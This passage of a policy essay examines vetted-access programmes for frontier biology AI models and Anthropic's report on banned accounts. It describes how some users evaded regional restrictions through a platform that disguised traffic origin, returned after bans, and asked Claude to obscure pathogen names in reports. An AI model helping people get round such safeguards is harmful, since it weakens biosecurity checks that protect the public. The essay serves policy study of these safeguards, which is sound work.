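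The result depends on malicious applicants failing more often than honest ones. If they are professional scientists with real posts and good references, they might pass 90% of the time, like everyone else. The developer would then approve 180 of them and turn away 980 honest people, and malicious applicants would still make up 2% of those approved. In practice, vetting would probably help a little, because some attackers would not apply to a programme that records their names.

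Vetting also affects how strict the public filter can be. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August, it promised to close the remaining gap for professionals "through trusted access pathways". A company can justify a wide filter more easily if virologists have another way to get access. But the most influential virologists may stop complaining once they have exemptions, which would give the company less reason to fix the filter for the rest.

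OpenAI also expects other developers' models to become capable of similar work, and wants defenders to build screening tools, early-warning systems and vaccines before less responsible people can use those abilities to cause harm. If OpenAI is right, every month a vaccine laboratory waits for approval sets back safety as well as science.

How much a researcher gains from approval depends on the work. On the research tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point gap is negligible, so a scientist doing general computational work loses almost nothing by using the public model, Fable. The gap is probably much larger in molecular design, which Fable hands to Opus. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scores 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target,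 but gives no Fable score.

### Who is likely to miss out

These programmes are all built around organisations. That suits a large drug company, which already has a compliance department and a contract with OpenAI. OpenAI named Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the early customers for GPT-Rosalind.

A start-up with three employees may be doing equally legitimate work, but it would struggle to show that it separates the duties of its privileged users or has someone responsible for insider threats. It must also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that breaks the terms. If the start-up builds software for other laboratories, approval would not help much, because OpenAI's customers cannot build GPT-Rosalind into products for outside users.

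Independent scientists are worse off, because the form for general models asks for an organisational affiliation and a purpose consistent with an institution's mission. Someone who has retired from a university or works alone has neither. Students can get access, but only through a supervisor. The principal investigator of a US university laboratory can apply for the Rosalind Academic Plan and manage its members, and supervised education is an approved use of the general models. A student whose supervisor doesn't apply has no obvious way to apply alone.

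Access also depends on location, because the Academic Plan, which includes free seats, is open only to laboratories at US universities. A university in Kenya or Bangladesh would need an Enterprise or Business agreement, and published prices for GPT-Rosalind took effect in October. Rosalind Biodefense accepts applicants from anywhere, and OpenAI sponsors their access. But it is for teams building defensive tools, so a laboratory studying an ordinary crop disease or a neglected parasite might not qualify.

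Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered researchers around the world 10,000 free or discounted seats for a year. These subscriptions lower the price for biologists but don't include Mythos, so they don't help with the filter. Even approved users abroad may have less dependable access than Americans. After export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in the summer, Anthropic announced that it had restored the model for "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval.

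Anthropic does not offer its services in certain countries, and scientists who live in them can't apply, whatever their credentials.

An exemption can hurt the careers of scientists who don't qualify, even though they keep the model they had before, because their laboratories compete for grants and patents against others with a better one. One reply to these complaints, that an exemption makes some scientists better off and nobody worse off, is therefore only partly true. At launch, GPT-Rosalind had a real but partial advantage over the general-purpose GPT-5.4, beating it on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of practical research skills.

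The Discovery tier is a better reply. It gives organisations that don't need frontier models a specialised model in exchange for closer monitoring. Small laboratories should find it easier to qualify if companies can monitor users more closely instead of demanding more paperwork. Neither company has shown that monitoring can replace vetting for an individual with no institution.

Safety monitoring can conflict with drug companies' need to keep unpublished results confidential. By default, Anthropic requires Mythos users to let it keep their data for 30 days for this monitoring. It is developing an alternative that would run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until then, some cybersecurity customers can keep existing agreements that Anthropic will retain none of their data, but the page lists no such exception for biologists.

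### A private company as gatekeeper

OpenAI decides who counts as a legitimate researcher. Under the general-model programme, it can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund, and can change the terms by posting new ones. Applicants can ask about a decision on GPT-Rosalind by following the instructions in the notice they received, but this is not an independent appeal. OpenAI said in *Request access*, its form for the preview version, that organisations it could not accept might be eligible later.

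OpenAI sells the models, so it gains from approving large customers and loses little by neglecting a small one. It would also be blamed for an attack, while hardly anyone would notice if it wrongly rejected an applicant. These incentives are a reason to want figures on rejections, by country and type of institution, that an outsider could examine, though they don't prove that OpenAI decides unfairly.

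A company has some claim to decide who gets access. It can see how people use the model, it can act within hours, and it is responsible for what it releases. A developer that believed its model could help cause a pandemic would be reckless to answer everyone while waiting for a government to set up a licensing office. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a 2025 commentary for NTI, Teran praised OpenAI's precautions but asked what vetting would ensure that qualified researchers got access. The published forms now show what an applicant must supply, but not how OpenAI weighs it.

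Public bodies already vet scientists for other purposes. The US government checks the people who work with select agents, and NIH committees decide who may use sensitive human genetic data. The long waits at NIH suggest that public vetting would not necessarily be easier on applicants. Neither system was designed to decide who may ask a chatbot a question, and a security clearance for one pathogen is little help in judging a request to design a protein.

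The most developed public scheme for verified access is the plan by Bloomfield and colleagues for biosecurity data levels. It includes guaranteed deadlines and independent appeals, which OpenAI's published terms lack, but it covers only training data, not the use of a finished model. The EU's code of practice leaves any vetting of users to the developer.

For now, a laboratory that wants to use both GPT-Rosalind and Mythos has to satisfy two companies separately. This duplication wastes time, but if the companies shared a single list, one mistaken rejection would exclude an applicant from every model.

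### The accounts that Anthropic banned

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. The proposed research concerned how well the virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic described the case in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), along with four others in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons.

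The classifier had already blocked every exchange about the application. Anthropic still investigated because the application suggested that civilian researchers were involved, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

Investigators connected the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists at civilian and military institutions. The scientists worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and the platform disguised where its traffic came from. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the case and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

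Similar research could lead to better vaccines and treatments for chikungunya, which has no licensed drug. Anthropic called the people in all five cases "working scientists" and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It did not name the institutions or countries, partly because identifying the scientists could endanger them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way".

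The other cases were just as ambiguous. One researcher spent several weeks discussing with Claude how bird flu adapts to mammals. This knowledge could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, or help someone make one. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with a plan in its early stages. In about an hour, another user had Claude draft an entire grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox and mpox. The last two cases involved toxins and venoms, which the researchers said they hoped to develop into medicines.

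Anthropic says it banned the accounts in the toxin and venom cases for evading its regional restrictions. Those bans therefore don't show that the same research would be unacceptable from a scientist in a supported country.

Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before publication, told The New York Times that it showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic did not establish that anyone was developing a weapon. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN report by McPhillips, described about 35 research efforts found in a 30-day review as potentially concerning. Anthropic had written that most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

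### What a credential or a stated purpose is worth

Anthropic thought that the bird flu researcher was working in a credible institutional setting, and that some of the other scientists belonged to state research programmes. Checking only whether users were real biologists would probably have let these scientists through. Their cases are closer to the second version of the vetting example, in which worrying applicants pass as often as anyone else, though nobody knows whether these scientists were malicious.

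Anthropic was suspicious because of the combination of the topic, the institution and the concealment. Each is weaker evidence than it appears. A military connection alone cannot disqualify a laboratory, since OpenAI works with a defence laboratory at Johns Hopkins and supplies GPT-Rosalind to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The companies are judging which government a laboratory answers to. Weber defended that approach to The New York Times, saying that Russia, China and North Korea still develop prohibited biological weapons and that their researchers should therefore have no access to such models.

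That is a serious argument for excluding state weapons programmes, but it also excludes many other people. Anthropic's 30-day review covered activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and even there most of the research was ordinary. On the company's own evidence, such an affiliation is a poor guide to whether a project is dangerous.

Concealment is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including cancer research. One researcher did something more troubling and asked Claude to keep the identities of the biological agents vague in official progress reports. Even that could reflect commercial or state secrecy about harmless work, though Anthropic had good reason to be wary.

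A stated purpose is even weaker evidence. The venom researcher's stated goal was to find painkillers and antidepressants, and it may well have been sincere. But some of the toxins in the collection are subject to export controls because they could incapacitate people. In the chikungunya case, later documents described the changes to the virus in more reassuring terms, but Anthropic took those documents as a sign that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

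Applicants can also be honestly mistaken about the purpose of their work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The attestations in OpenAI's form are therefore more useful for holding an organisation to its word afterwards than for discovering what it intends.

Anthropic concludes from the cases that trusted user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". In two of the five cases, its classifier mostly let the work through, by design, because it was built to keep novices away from known weapons. The company argues that no classifier can both permit such research and prevent its misuse, because a classifier cannot reliably identify what a specialist intends. The cases support this claim well, but they are much weaker evidence that vetting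 would do better, since none of these users had been vetted.

None of the biological cases involved Mythos models, which Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. This is consistent with effective vetting, but the vetting had had little opportunity to fail, because few organisations had access to Mythos by August 2026, when the report's coverage ends.
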